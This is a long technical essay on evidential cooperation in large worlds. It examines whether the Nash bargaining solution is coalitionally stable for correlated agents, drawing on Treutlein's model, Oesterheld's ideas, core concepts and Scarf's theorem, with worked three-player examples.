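# Coalitional stability of the Nash bargaining compromise in evidential cooperation in large worlds

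## How cooperation without contact becomes a bargaining problem

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that agents who can never meet, communicate or affect one another should still act partly on each other's values. An agent's decision to compromise gives it evidence that similar agents elsewhere are deciding the same way, and if enough of them do, each is better off by its own values. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, set out the idea under the name multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, built a game-theoretic model of it and found that under the compromise that looks most natural, the Nash bargaining solution, some cooperators can do better by leaving and compromising only among themselves.

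### From two copies to a large universe

The simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose two artificial agents with identical source code play it with no causal link between them. Because they run the same computation on the same problem, they will either both cooperate or both defect, and each does better if both cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this style of reasoning superrationality in 1983.

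The same reasoning extends to larger groups. In a game that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, 20 people who reason alike each send in either "C" or "D". Each "C" adds $2 to every other participant's payoff, and each "D" adds $5 to the sender's own. If everyone sends "D", each gets $5, and if everyone sends "C", each gets $38. A lone defector would get $43, but someone who knows that the others think the same way has little reason to expect to be the only one defecting.

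Evidential decision theory recommends cooperation here because it ranks each act by the expected utility conditional on performing it. Functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, also recommends it, as do some variants of causal decision theory, including Wolfgang Spohn's. Standard causal decision theory favours defection because it considers only what an act causes. Oesterheld rejects this view but reports that specialists in decision theory are especially likely to take the causal side in Newcomb's problem, the field's standard test case. The argument for ECL therefore applies only to agents who reject or at least doubt standard causal decision theory. Treutlein thinks some doubt may be enough, because the stakes could be large.

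People on Earth seldom reason alike closely enough for this to matter, and they usually have better evidence about their neighbours than their own choices provide. But a very large universe probably contains vast numbers of civilizations beyond causal reach, and some of their members will think about such problems much as humans do. With so many of them, even a weak correlation with each one can matter. In Oesterheld's illustration, if cooperating makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, one should expect ten million more cooperators.

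These agents also have something to trade if their values differ and they care about what happens far away. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live where little suffering remains. One more unit of their effort might then achieve 1 unit of value by their own standard, or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who care about happiness or art. Elsewhere, an art lover might live in a world that is already fascinating but full of misery, where they could do more to reduce suffering than to promote art. Both gain if each serves the other's values, but neither can send a message or enforce a promise, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

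Agents need not be helped by the same agents they help. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group, has published much of the writing on ECL. Its *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* advises agents to help whichever values they can help most, expecting that whoever is best placed to help their own values will do likewise. One agent may benefit a second, who benefits a third, who benefits the first. Treutlein observes that such circles allow larger gains but also let in participants who receive benefits and provide none.

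All of this requires agents who reason alike but value different things. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that humans or early AI systems have many such partners, and argues that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values. If so, most of an agent's correlated counterparts would already want what it wants, leaving little to trade. According to its *Overview* of the subject, CLR does not currently count ECL among its research priorities.

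### Why someone has to select a compromise

"Cooperate" picks out a single action for identical agents in identical positions, but not for agents whose resources and values differ. Oesterheld imagines three correlated players who own cake and cannot talk to each other. Player 1 has one strawberry and one vanilla cake and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Player 2 has three vanilla cakes and likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. Player 3 has one strawberry cake and likes both equally. Infinitely many redistributions would make all three happier, and each player must decide what to send without knowing which redistribution the others have in mind.

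A simplifying assumption makes the problem tractable. Utilities are additively separable if each player's utility is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action:

uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = uᵢ₁(a₁) + uᵢ₂(a₂) + … + uᵢₙ(aₙ)

Here uᵢⱼ(aⱼ) is the value of player j's action to player i. Adding these values to get player i's total utility is natural when the players live in causally disconnected places, and it works for a total utilitarian, who adds up well-being wherever it occurs. It fails for an average utilitarian, and for someone who wants a theorem to have at least one proof somewhere in the universe but sees no value in a second. When utilities do add up this way, each player has its own set of payoff vectors that it can produce for everyone. The feasible set, meaning all the vectors of expected utilities that the players can jointly produce, then consists of every sum that takes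 one vector from each player's set.

A good compromise should be Pareto optimal: no alternative should make someone better off without making someone else worse off. An old theorem of John Harsanyi's gives the general form. Suppose a compromise utility function always rates one option at least as highly as another when every player does. Then it must be a weighted sum of the players' utility functions. Treutlein proves that under additive separability the players must also all use the same weights, at least if the boundaries of their menus are smooth. (At a kink, slightly different weights can lead to the same choice.)

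Suppose one player can produce 2 units of utility for a partner by giving up 1 of her own, while he can produce only 1 unit for her per unit he gives up. If she gives up 2 units and he gives up 3, she receives 3 and he receives 4, so each ends up 1 unit ahead. Opportunities like this disappear only when everyone trades off the players' utilities at the same rates, which means everyone maximizes the same weighted sum of those utilities.

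This leaves the weights open. Equal weights alone will not do, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Multiplying a player's function by 100 leaves their preferences unchanged but gives them a hundred times the influence on the sum, so the functions must first be put on a common scale. Oesterheld considers setting everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1, but rejects this because some agents could end up worse off than with no compromise. For example, a millionaire who has to devote half her resources to a beggar's goals gets little in return. Oesterheld finds it more promising to scale the functions so that all have the same variance across outcomes, which under certain assumptions gives every participant equal voting power.

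Treutlein's objection is that variance normalization can have the same defect. The counterexample has two players with two actions each:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoff to 1 | Payoff to 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | a₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁ | b₂ | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| b₁ | a₂ | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| b₁ | b₂ | −4 | 2 | −2 |

If both players pursue only their own values, they choose a₁ and a₂ and get 0 each. With the four outcomes equally likely, the two utility functions have the same variance, so normalizing doesn't change the ranking of the sums. The largest sum comes from b₁ and a₂, where player 1 gets −1 rather than 0, so a rational player 1 would decline to take part.

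In this stark example, Player 1 cannot get more than 0 in any outcome, so no bargain could have helped that player. Treutlein's bargaining model excludes such games by assuming that everyone has something to gain. The example shows that the rule can require a pure sacrifice, but Treutlein leaves open how often the rule goes wrong where real trades exist. Still, Oesterheld already accepts the principle behind the objection, since he asks for a compromise with equal gains for everyone.

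The cake problem illustrates another difficulty with starting from weights. Under almost any fixed weights, the strawberry cake and the vanilla cake each go entirely to one player, so at least one of the three players gets nothing. Treutlein therefore proposes choosing a point in the feasible set first and then deriving the weights from it.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Economists have a theory for choosing such points. A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point, d, which lists the payoffs each player is taken to get if there is no compromise. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, solved the two-person case, assuming that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. The Nash bargaining solution (NBS), in its general form, is the feasible payoff vector x that maximizes the product of the players' gains,

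(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ),

among vectors that give nobody less than the disagreement payoff. Since players may randomize, the feasible set is convex, and as long as some outcome benefits everyone there is exactly one such vector.

Treutlein works through a case with two players. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice spends A of hers on her own goals and the rest on Bob's, while Bob spends B of his on Alice's goals and the rest on his own. Alice's utility is A + B. Bob's goals have diminishing returns in each place, so his utility is √(2(10 − A)) + √(2(5 − B)).

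If each looks after only their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. That is the disagreement point, (10, √10), and it is wasteful. The first unit Alice spends on Bob would be worth about 1.41 to him, whereas the fifth unit he spends on himself is worth only about 0.33. The NBS maximizes

(A + B − 10) × (√(2(10 − A)) + √(2(5 − B)) − √10),

which happens at A ≈ 8.15 and B ≈ 3.15. Alice gives up about 1.85 units for Bob's goals, and Bob gives up 3.15 for hers. Alice ends with about 11.31 and Bob with about 3.84, gains of 1.31 and 0.68.

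Both now spend 1.85 units on Bob, so the rate of exchange between their utilities is the same in both places, as the theorem on common weights requires. Each acts as if maximizing Alice's utility plus about 1.92 times Bob's. The bargain produced that weight, so neither had to start with a view about how Alice's satisfaction compares with Bob's.

The disagreement point, meaning the payoffs if there is no compromise, had to be supplied, and it strains the analogy with bargaining. Negotiators know what happens if talks fail, but ECL involves no talks, and Treutlein leaves open what these payoffs should be. The obvious candidate is what happens when everyone pursues their own values, though his stability results later count against it.

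### Why distant agents might settle on it

Treutlein's main reason for applying a theory of negotiation to agents who never negotiate is that the NBS could be a Schelling point, an option that agents who cannot communicate can each expect the others to pick. The NBS is a simple rule with plausible axioms behind it, so reasoners elsewhere might also find it. ECL also resembles acausal trade, in which agents strike deals by simulating one another, which Treutlein thinks probably only superhuman AI systems could do. An ECL agent has to work out what a similar agent would choose while that agent is working out the same thing, and this raises many of the same questions as acausal trade.

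The axioms require that no player does worse than at the disagreement point and that the outcome is Pareto optimal. Rescaling a player's utility function should make no real difference, and neither should relabelling the players. Treutlein has a reservation about this last condition, anonymity, because under it only the joint feasible set matters, not how much each player contributes to that set.

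One more axiom is needed to single out the NBS. In Nash's version, removing options other than the chosen outcome must not change the choice. The proof for two players starts by rescaling the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). Every feasible point must then lie on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, since some mixture of (1, 1) with a point above the line would have a product greater than 1. The feasible set can then be enclosed in a square that is symmetric between the players and has one side along that line. In the square, (1, 1) is the only outcome that is both symmetric and efficient. By the new axiom, removing the extra options does not change the choice, so (1, 1) is also the solution of the original problem.

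Critics have disputed that axiom, but another can replace it. Lensberg (1985), in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, generalizes a condition of Harsanyi's into what he calls multilateral stability. It requires that if some players' payoffs are fixed at the solution and the remaining players bargain again over what is left, they arrive at the same payoffs as before. Together with Pareto optimality, anonymity and invariance to rescaling, this axiom also uniquely determines the NBS. Treutlein finds it very appealing.

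A solution can satisfy multilateral stability and still give a subgroup good reason to leave, although the name suggests otherwise. Lensberg considers a subgroup that renegotiates within the agreement, with every outsider's payoff held constant, and cannot take its resources and leave. In his setting, no group smaller than the whole can achieve anything alone, so, as he puts it, "there is no room for coalitions."

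Models of actual haggling provide a different kind of support for the NBS. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, analysed two bargainers who take turns making offers and who either are impatient or face a risk that talks break down. Each version has a single equilibrium, and its outcome approaches the NBS as the impatience or risk becomes negligible. For more players, Okada (2010), in *The Nash bargaining solution in general n-person cooperative games*, also derives the NBS from a bargaining game, but only if it belongs to what he calls the Nash core, a requirement meant to make it immune to deviations by coalitions. Treutlein cites this result among the evidence for the NBS, but whether the NBS meets that requirement in ECL is the question at issue.

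The Schelling point argument is informal, as Treutlein says, and rests on a judgement of psychological plausibility. It is based partly on the fact that searches for papers on the NBS return more than ten times as many results as searches for its best-known rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives all players the same fraction of their best possible gain. Treutlein concedes that Nash's fame and head start may explain some of this difference. Fame on Earth is weak evidence about other civilizations. The simplicity of the rule, which maximizes the product of the players' gains, is probably better evidence.

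### What the model assumes

Treutlein assumes finitely many agents and finite utilities, although an infinite universe is the most likely setting for ECL and may well contain a continuum of value systems. Agents commit to a compromise once and do not revise it when they learn more about their own circumstances. The model also assumes correlations between agents without explaining where they come from. Other parts of the report allow for uncertainty about who else exists and what they want, but the stability analysis assumes complete information, meaning that everyone knows the other players, their options and their utility functions.

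The problem arises because a bargaining game assumes that either everyone accepts the compromise, or it fails and everyone gets the disagreement payoff. Since a single refusal ends the agreement, even a large group of dissatisfied players has a reason to stay in it. Treutlein acknowledges that ECL does not work like this, because any group of players could compromise among themselves and leave the others out.

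## How a subgroup gains by leaving the Nash compromise

A three-player game is enough to show what happens when groups can leave the compromise. A coalition is any subset of the players, and the grand coalition is all of them. A coalition blocks an outcome if it can secure strictly more for every member. The core is the set of feasible payoff vectors that no coalition blocks, and an outcome is stable if it is in the core. The payoffs a coalition can secure generally depend on how outsiders respond, but in the game below they are the same whether outsiders try to minimize those payoffs or pursue their own values.

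### Two players who do better alone

Treutlein gives each player three options. Each option produces some utility for players 1, 2 and 3, in that order:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | (3, 0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Player 2 | (0, 3, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Player 3 | (0, 0, 3) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

Each player's payoff is the sum of what it gets from all three players' actions. Option 1 is what each player would choose if it cared only about its own values. If all three choose it, they get 3 each, so the disagreement point is (3, 3, 3). Players 1 and 2 can help each other at little loss to themselves, since option 2 lowers the chooser's payoff by 0.5 and raises the other's by 2.5. If both choose it, they get 5 each. Player 3 can also raise each of their payoffs by 0.5, but only by lowering its own by 3.

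The NBS has players 1 and 2 help player 3 as well. Let s be the total weight they put on option 3, from 0 if neither uses it to 2 if both always do, with the rest of their weight on option 2. Moving one unit of weight from option 2 to option 3 costs players 1 and 2 half a unit each and gives player 3 two units. Players 1 and 2 then get 5 − s/2 each, and player 3, who stays with option 1, gets 3 + 2s. Subtracting the disagreement payoffs, the product of the gains is

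(2 − s/2)² × 2s.

Its derivative is 2(2 − s/2)(2 − 3s/2), which is zero at s = 4/3. Players 1 and 2 could reach this value by each choosing option 3 with probability 2/3. The payoffs would then be (4.33, 4.33, 5.67).

This calculation assumed that players 1 and 2 never use option 1 and that player 3 always does. We can check this using the weights implied by the NBS, which are inversely proportional to the players' gains and so equal 2, 2 and 1. With those weights, options 2 and 3 are each worth 10 when player 1 or 2 chooses them, and option 1 is worth only 6. For player 3, option 1 is worth 3 and the others are worth 2. The assumption is therefore correct, since no player can raise the weighted sum by choosing differently.

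But players 1 and 2 can get 5 each without player 3, and 5 is more than 4.33. They block the NBS.

The outcome they would bring about, (5, 5, 3), is stable. Together, players 1 and 2 can produce at most 10 units for themselves, so they cannot both get more than 5. Either one could get at most 3.5 by pairing with player 3, and player 3 can get at most 3 alone. No change would make all three better off. If player 1 moved fully from option 2 to option 3, player 3 would receive 2 units but would have to give up 3 to compensate players 1 and 2 for their losses. Every stable outcome of this game leaves player 3 with exactly 3, because anything more would have to come out of what the other two can secure for themselves.

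The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same problem. The most player 1 or 2 could get in any outcome is 6, a gain of 3, while player 3 could get 7, a gain of 4. The solution gives each player the same fraction of their maximum gain. Here that fraction is a half, which gives payoffs of (4.5, 4.5, 5), so players 1 and 2 would still rather leave. The solution's supporters consider it fairer than the NBS because players with better prospects receive more. Treutlein points out that player 3, who has the best prospects here, contributes least.

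### Player 3's veto

Player 3 does nothing for the others at the NBS. It chooses option 1, as it would without a compromise, and its payoff rises from 3 to 5.67.

Player 3 owes this to the rules of bargaining. If players 1 and 2 bargained by themselves, starting from 3 each, the NBS would give them 5 each. When player 3 is included, its refusal would return everyone to (3, 3, 3). It can therefore veto a trade between players 1 and 2 that does not involve it, and the NBS rewards it for not doing so. The formula cannot correct for this because it does not include what each player contributed.

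For Treutlein, an important part of fairness is that no player or group should contribute very little to the compromise while gaining a lot from it. Stability enforces this, since the others can leave a player who contributes little. Unlike most talk of fair shares, stability also doesn't depend on comparing gains between players. The scale of each utility function is arbitrary, so it means little that player 3's gain of 2.67 is twice the others' 1.33. Players 1 and 2 can see that the NBS is unstable by comparing 4.33 with 5, each on their own scale.

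Oesterheld also wants rewards to depend on what participants put in, and suggests making gains proportional to the resources a value system invests. This might give player 3 more than a standard based on contribution in Treutlein's sense, which depends partly on luck. Player 3 could control as many resources as the others but live where those resources do little for anyone else.

### Leaving without contact

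In an ordinary coalitional game, players 1 and 2 would leave by making an agreement, but in ECL neither can propose one. All player 1 can do is choose option 2 every time, instead of mixing it with option 3, and consider what this choice indicates about player 2.

Player 1 gets 5 if player 2 makes the same switch, and 2.5 if player 2 goes back to pursuing only its own values. If player 1, on deciding to switch, would assign probability q to the first response and 1 − q to the second, it expects 2.5 + 2.5q from switching. This is more than the 4.33 from staying if q is above about 0.73.

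Player 1 might instead believe that player 2 will follow the NBS regardless. Player 1 would then get about 4.67 by switching to option 2 but 5.17 from option 1, so it would not cooperate at all. Treutlein proves more generally that if players treat each other's actions as independent, the only equilibria are Nash equilibria, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own action. Here that means (3, 3, 3). Any cooperation requires players to believe that departing from it would be evidence that others are acting less favorably to them.

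Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, models such beliefs as a dependency equilibrium, a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which each action with positive probability has the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. In a simple prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the players are nearly sure that both will cooperate, and put the remaining probability on both defecting, then the conditional expected utility is 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating is better for each. If they were certain that both would cooperate, the expected utility conditional on defecting would be undefined, so Spohn defines the equilibrium as a limit of beliefs that give every action positive probability.

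Spohn concedes that such beliefs can look like "causal nonsense", because each player's choice seems to depend on the other's. He answers that a correlation may point to a common cause behind both choices, with no causal loop between them. In ECL, the agents have no shared history, so the similarity of their reasoning has to play this role. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, a later paper by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, keeps the choices causally independent and drops only the assumption of probabilistic independence.

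Spohn also proved, for two players, that any combination of definite actions is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both as some Nash equilibrium. Treutlein extends the theorem to many players, to uncertainty about who the others are, and to continuous choices such as the mixtures that the NBS requires here. In the proof, everyone is almost certain of the desired outcome and puts the small remaining probability on the Nash equilibrium. A player who deviates from the desired outcome then has evidence that the others are playing the Nash equilibrium, so it can expect at most its Nash payoff, which is no better than its payoff from the desired outcome.

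The theorem covers the NBS, since every player gets more than 3. It also covers (5, 5, 3), where players 1 and 2 get more than 3 and player 3 gets exactly 3. Many other outcomes are covered too, and Treutlein acknowledges that the concept rules out little. The theorem shows that some belief would support each compromise, but not that similar agents have reason to hold that belief.

The belief that the proof uses to support the NBS is hard to justify in this game. Player 1 would have to think that if it switched to option 2, player 2 would stop cooperating altogether. This in effect restores the veto, because one departure again ends the whole deal. But players 1 and 2 have mirror-image options and the same reason to prefer (5, 5, 3). If player 1 acts on that reason, it is natural to infer that player 2 does too. A player who thinks this likely enough should leave, so the NBS is no longer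 an equilibrium under that belief.

This inference is easy with three players, two of whom are in matching positions. But twenty players can form more than a million coalitions, and everyone who leaves has to settle on the same one without talking. The grand coalition is at least an obvious choice, but Treutlein warns that if it is unstable, finding coalitions would be a difficult problem and ECL would be even harder to carry out. Treutlein also lists as an open question whether the inference "if I choose the NBS, other players are likely to do so, too" can be rigorously justified, and the same question arises for every smaller compromise.

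### When exclusion is a correlated policy

Defenders of the larger compromise can give a reply that is not available in ordinary coalition theory. By leaving out player 3, players 1 and 2 follow a policy of excluding those who contribute little. Agents who reason like them may follow the same policy in other cases, where players 1 and 2, or others with their values, are the ones who contribute little.

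Oesterheld develops this argument with a "donation ladder". Participants stand in a long line without knowing their places. Each can either add $5 to the next person's payoff or take $2 for themselves. Nobody can repay the person who helps them, so reciprocity gives them no reason to help. But someone who helps has reason to think that the person before them, who reasons the same way, is helping too, and $5 is better than $2. On this view, player 3's inability to return a favour is no reason to exclude it. Oesterheld would exclude only agents who do not cooperate on the basis of such correlations. Every cooperator knows that this rule will never exclude them, whereas any stricter rule would give them reason to fear that it might.

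Treutlein's numbers show roughly how strong the reply is. Suppose a value system plays many games like this one, with payoffs in the same units throughout, and everyone adopts whatever policy it adopts. It is in player 3's weak position with probability p and in a strong position otherwise. With the NBS it gets 4.33 when strong and 5.67 when weak, an average of 4.33 + 1.33p. With exclusion it gets 5 when strong and 3 when weak, an average of 5 − 2p. Including weak contributors is therefore better on average if p is greater than 1/5. If the three positions are equally likely, inclusion averages 4.78 and exclusion 4.33.

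These figures assume perfect correlation. When correlation is weaker, Oesterheld calculates that helping is worthwhile only if the other agent's gain exceeds the helper's loss divided by P(C|C) − P(C|D), the amount by which one agent's cooperation raises the probability that the other cooperates. If each agent is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, this difference is 0.6, so the gain must exceed five-thirds of the loss. Players 1 and 2 may well resemble each other more than they resemble the agents who could exclude them elsewhere. If so, each player's switch would be strong evidence that the other switches too, but weak evidence that they will be excluded. Oesterheld leaves open how much cooperators would cluster by strength of correlation.

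Some clustering may be harmless. Lukas Gloor's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2018) describes "compromise clusters" in which four value systems work on one shared priority while four others work on another. Each agent directly benefits only its own cluster, but agents elsewhere who choose priorities the same way form useful clusters too. Gloor also argues that including more value systems is not always better, because each new participant takes a share of everyone's attention and working out what obscure value systems want takes effort. On his account, the gains come from shared priorities and from agents doing what they are best placed to do, so the number of participants matters less.

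This is a defence of small compromises, but it does not cover the exclusion of player 3. Gloor justifies leaving out value systems by the effort of thinking about them, and says that an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would include everyone. In Treutlein's game, everyone already knows what player 3 wants and how to provide it. Players 1 and 2 would leave player 3 out because they gain more that way. This is close to a mistake that Gloor calls "superrationalizing", which means adopting a seemingly neutral rule because it suits one's own position, and then expecting agents in other positions to adopt it as well.

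The reply also depends on how much agents know. In a version of the donation ladder where participants know their places, the first person has no reason to help because nobody can help them. The second can work this out and stops helping too, and so on down the line. Oesterheld proposes that agents be updateless, meaning they act on the policy they would have committed to before learning their positions. Players 1 and 2 would then include player 3 because they might have been in its place.

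Gloor illustrates the idea with two brothers sharing a pizza. Before knowing who will be hungrier, both would do well to agree that the hungrier one gets more, and an updateless brother keeps to this even if he turns out to be less hungry. But Gloor doubts that ECL should rely on this idea. People may be unable to follow through once they know they are on the losing side. There may also be no true original position, because even someone who has thought little about it will have a rough idea of whether their values stand to gain. Someone who commits because they expect to win cannot infer that those who expect to lose will commit too, so a small asymmetry can break the correlation that ECL depends on. Gloor calls these remarks probably confused in parts, but the last objection is serious. Oesterheld is less worried, arguing that nobody knows enough about the whole multiverse to be confident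 where their values stand in it.

If that is right, the reply has some force, because real agents would have to allow for being player 3. It has much less force against the example as Treutlein states it, where everyone knows the whole table, which is meant to include all the cooperators and everything they can do for one another. Players 1 and 2 know that they are not player 3, and there is no other game in which excluding player 3 could harm them. Oesterheld's reasoning for excluding non-cooperators then applies to them too, because they can safely adopt a rule that they know will never affect them.

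Even for agents who are unsure of their position, the reply supports including player 3 without supporting the NBS in particular. If players 1 and 2 always chose option 3, the payoffs would be (4, 4, 7). A value system equally likely to be in any of the three positions would then get 5 on average, compared with 4.78 under the NBS.

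## When a stable outcome exists

In the previous game, players 1 and 2 could get 5 each whatever player 3 did. But most coalitions have to predict what outsiders will do, and whether any stable outcome exists depends largely on those predictions.

### Three cores

The most cautious assumption is that outsiders will do whatever hurts the coalition most. A coalition can then secure given payoffs for its members only if they have a joint action that guarantees each of them at least that much, whatever the outsiders do. The alpha-core, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1961, is the set of feasible payoff vectors that no coalition blocks by this standard.

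Treutlein regards threats as undesirable in ECL and so also considers milder expectations. When utilities are additively separable, a matrix A can represent them, with Aᵢⱼ standing for what player i would contribute to player j if left out of j's coalition. A coalition P can then secure the payoffs x if its members have actions such that, for every member j,

xⱼ ≤ (sum of yᵢⱼ over members i) + (sum of Aᵢⱼ over outsiders i),

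where yᵢⱼ is what member i's action contributes to j. The A-core is the set of feasible payoff vectors that no coalition blocks under these expectations. If A lists what players contribute when they simply pursue their own values, the A-core is called the Nash-equilibrium core.

The alpha-core is the largest of these because coalitions block fewer outcomes when they are more pessimistic about outsiders. If a coalition can guarantee a result against every response, it can also get that result against the response listed in A. So a coalition that blocks an outcome when it expects the worst response would also block it when it expects A.

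### Why separability gives stability

Treutlein's main existence result is that, with additively separable utilities, the A-core is never empty for a particular choice of A. For this A, outsiders make no threats, but they may form their own coalitions, each of which may adopt any compromise that is Pareto optimal for its members. Aᵢⱼ is the least that player i would contribute to player j in any such compromise, across every coalition i could belong to, including i alone. The alpha-core contains this A-core, so with such utilities the alpha-core is never empty either.

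The proof relies on a theorem that Herbert Scarf published in 1967. A collection of coalitions is balanced if each coalition S can be given a nonnegative weight δ_S so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. In *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games*, Bludov and Musin (2025) picture each player as dividing one unit of time among coalitions, with every member of S giving it the same amount, δ_S. With three players, for instance, the three pairs form a balanced collection because each pair can be given a weight of ½.

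By Scarf's theorem, the core is nonempty if, whenever every coalition in a balanced collection can secure the payoffs x for its members, the grand coalition can achieve x too. In an example from Bludov and Musin, three players can transfer money freely. The three pairs would lose 22, 28 and 32, so running each pair half the time would lose 41. If the grand coalition loses 35, it can divide the loss as 8, 12 and 15, and nobody has reason to leave. If it loses 100, the core is empty.

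Treutlein shows that separable games meet Scarf's condition. The case of three pairs contains the main idea. Let yᵢⱼ(S) be what player i contributes to player j when coalition S forms, and suppose every pair can secure x for its members. Player 1 belongs to two pairs, so

x₁ ≤ y₁₁(12) + y₂₁(12) + A₃₁,

x₁ ≤ y₁₁(13) + y₃₁(13) + A₂₁.

Now let all three cooperate, with each player spending half its effort on what it would do in each of its two pairs. Player 1 then gets

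½[y₁₁(12) + y₁₁(13)] + ½[y₂₁(12) + y₂₁(23)] + ½[y₃₁(13) + y₃₁(23)].

This is the average of the right-hand sides of the two inequalities, except that y₂₁(23) and y₃₁(23) have replaced A₂₁ and A₃₁. The new terms are what players 2 and 3 contribute to player 1 while cooperating with each other. We can assume that each pair's compromise is Pareto optimal, since a pair that can secure x can do so with a Pareto optimal compromise. A₂₁ and A₃₁ are the least that players 2 and 3 contribute to player 1 in any such compromise, so the replacement cannot make player 1 worse off. Player 1 therefore gets at least x₁, and the same argument works for players 2 and 3.

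In general, player i mixes its coalition actions using the balancing weights, producing the payoffs

ŷᵢ = sum of δ_S yᵢ(S) over the coalitions S that contain i.

The weights add up to 1, so this mixture is available to player i. Take any other player j. The coalitions containing j but not i have the same total weight as those containing i but not j, because both totals equal 1 minus the weight of the coalitions containing both. In the coalitions containing only j, j was counting on Aᵢⱼ from i, who is an outsider. In those containing only i, j is the outsider and receives at least Aᵢⱼ from i. These amounts cancel, so j receives at least xⱼ overall.

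The choice of A matters in only one step of the argument, which requires a coalition's members to give outsiders at least what A lists. The argument would therefore also work for the Nash-equilibrium core in any game where cooperation within a coalition never leaves outsiders worse off than selfish behaviour would.

Scarf (1971), in *On the Existence of a Cooperative Solution*, proved that the alpha-core is nonempty under certain conditions. As stated in Askoura (2019), *On the core of normal form games with a continuum of players*, these are that each player chooses from a compact, convex set and has a payoff that is continuous and quasi-concave in everyone's actions taken together. Quasi-concavity means that a mixture of two joint actions is never worse for a player than the worse of the two. Separable expected utilities are linear in the players' probabilities and therefore quasi-concave,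 so Scarf's result already covered the part of Treutlein's theorem about the alpha-core. Song and Guo (2022), in *On Existence of α-Core Solutions for Games with Finite or Infinite Players*, have since given a short proof of Scarf's result using a fixed-point theorem.

Scarf's result doesn't cover Treutlein's smaller core, in which outsiders make no threats. *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core* (Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis, 2025) comes close by proving that the core is nonempty when each outsider is limited to actions it could take as a member of some coalition smaller than the grand coalition. But this limit matters only where joining a coalition changes which actions are possible, as when traders pool their goods. In Treutlein's model, players have the same actions available whichever coalition they join, so the core with limited outsiders is the same as the alpha-core.

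### When cooperation harms a third player

Treutlein shows with another three-player game that the Nash-equilibrium core can be empty. As before, each entry lists what an option contributes to players 1, 2 and 3:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | (5, 0, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |
| Player 2 | (0, 5, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |
| Player 3 | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

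If all three players pursue their own values, they choose option 1 and get (5, 5, 15). Player 3 does well because it also benefits from what the others want for themselves. But players 1 and 2 share a goal that option 2 serves. If both choose it, they get 8 each and player 3 drops to 5. If they instead choose option 3 while player 3 stays with option 1, the payoffs are (6, 6, 17), which is better for everyone than the Nash equilibrium of (5, 5, 15). Players 1 and 2 would block this compromise because they can get 8 each with option 2.

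Under the assumptions of the Nash-equilibrium core, player 3 can get 15 by leaving, because it expects the others to return to option 1. Treutlein concludes that a stable outcome would have to give the players at least (8, 8, 15). This is infeasible, because players 1 and 2 can both get 8 only if they both choose option 2, which leaves player 3 with 5.

Players 1 and 2 block only if both gain, so giving either of them 8 would prevent a block. This is also infeasible. If player 3 gets 15 and player 2 gets the 5 it can secure alone, player 1 can get at most about 7.1. The game is symmetric between players 1 and 2, so the core is empty.

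The averaging argument fails here. The coalitions {1, 2} and {3} form a balanced collection, each with weight 1. The proof would need players 1 and 2 to contribute at least 5 each to player 3 while cooperating with each other, but they contribute nothing to player 3. The direct calculation proves that the core is empty. The failure of the averaging argument would not prove this on its own because, as Bludov and Musin note, Scarf's condition is sufficient but not necessary for a nonempty core when players cannot transfer utility freely.

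The same game does have a stable outcome if A is defined as in Treutlein's theorem. Option 2 is a Pareto optimal compromise for players 1 and 2, so A lists contributions of 0 from each of them to player 3. Player 3 can then secure only 5, and nobody can block (8, 8, 5). Player 3 gets 10 units less in this outcome than if nobody had cooperated. No stable outcome of this game gives every player at least its Nash equilibrium payoff, which counts against using that equilibrium as the disagreement point.

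### What outsiders would really do

In this game, the Nash-equilibrium core seems to assume the wrong response to a departure, since players 1 and 2 would have no reason to stop cooperating with each other if player 3 left. Okada discusses a similar concept, the gamma-core, in which outsiders respond to a departing coalition only as individuals, and notes that it lacks consistency. His own Nash core assumes instead that the remaining players adopt the NBS among themselves. Players 1 and 2 would then choose option 2, so player 3 would again get only 5 by leaving, and (8, 8, 5) would remain stable.

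The alpha-core goes too far in the other direction. Okada reports a standard complaint that it relies on non-credible threats. Montero (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, makes the related point that assuming outsiders will organize themselves in either the worst or the best possible way for a coalition ignores what is good for the outsiders.

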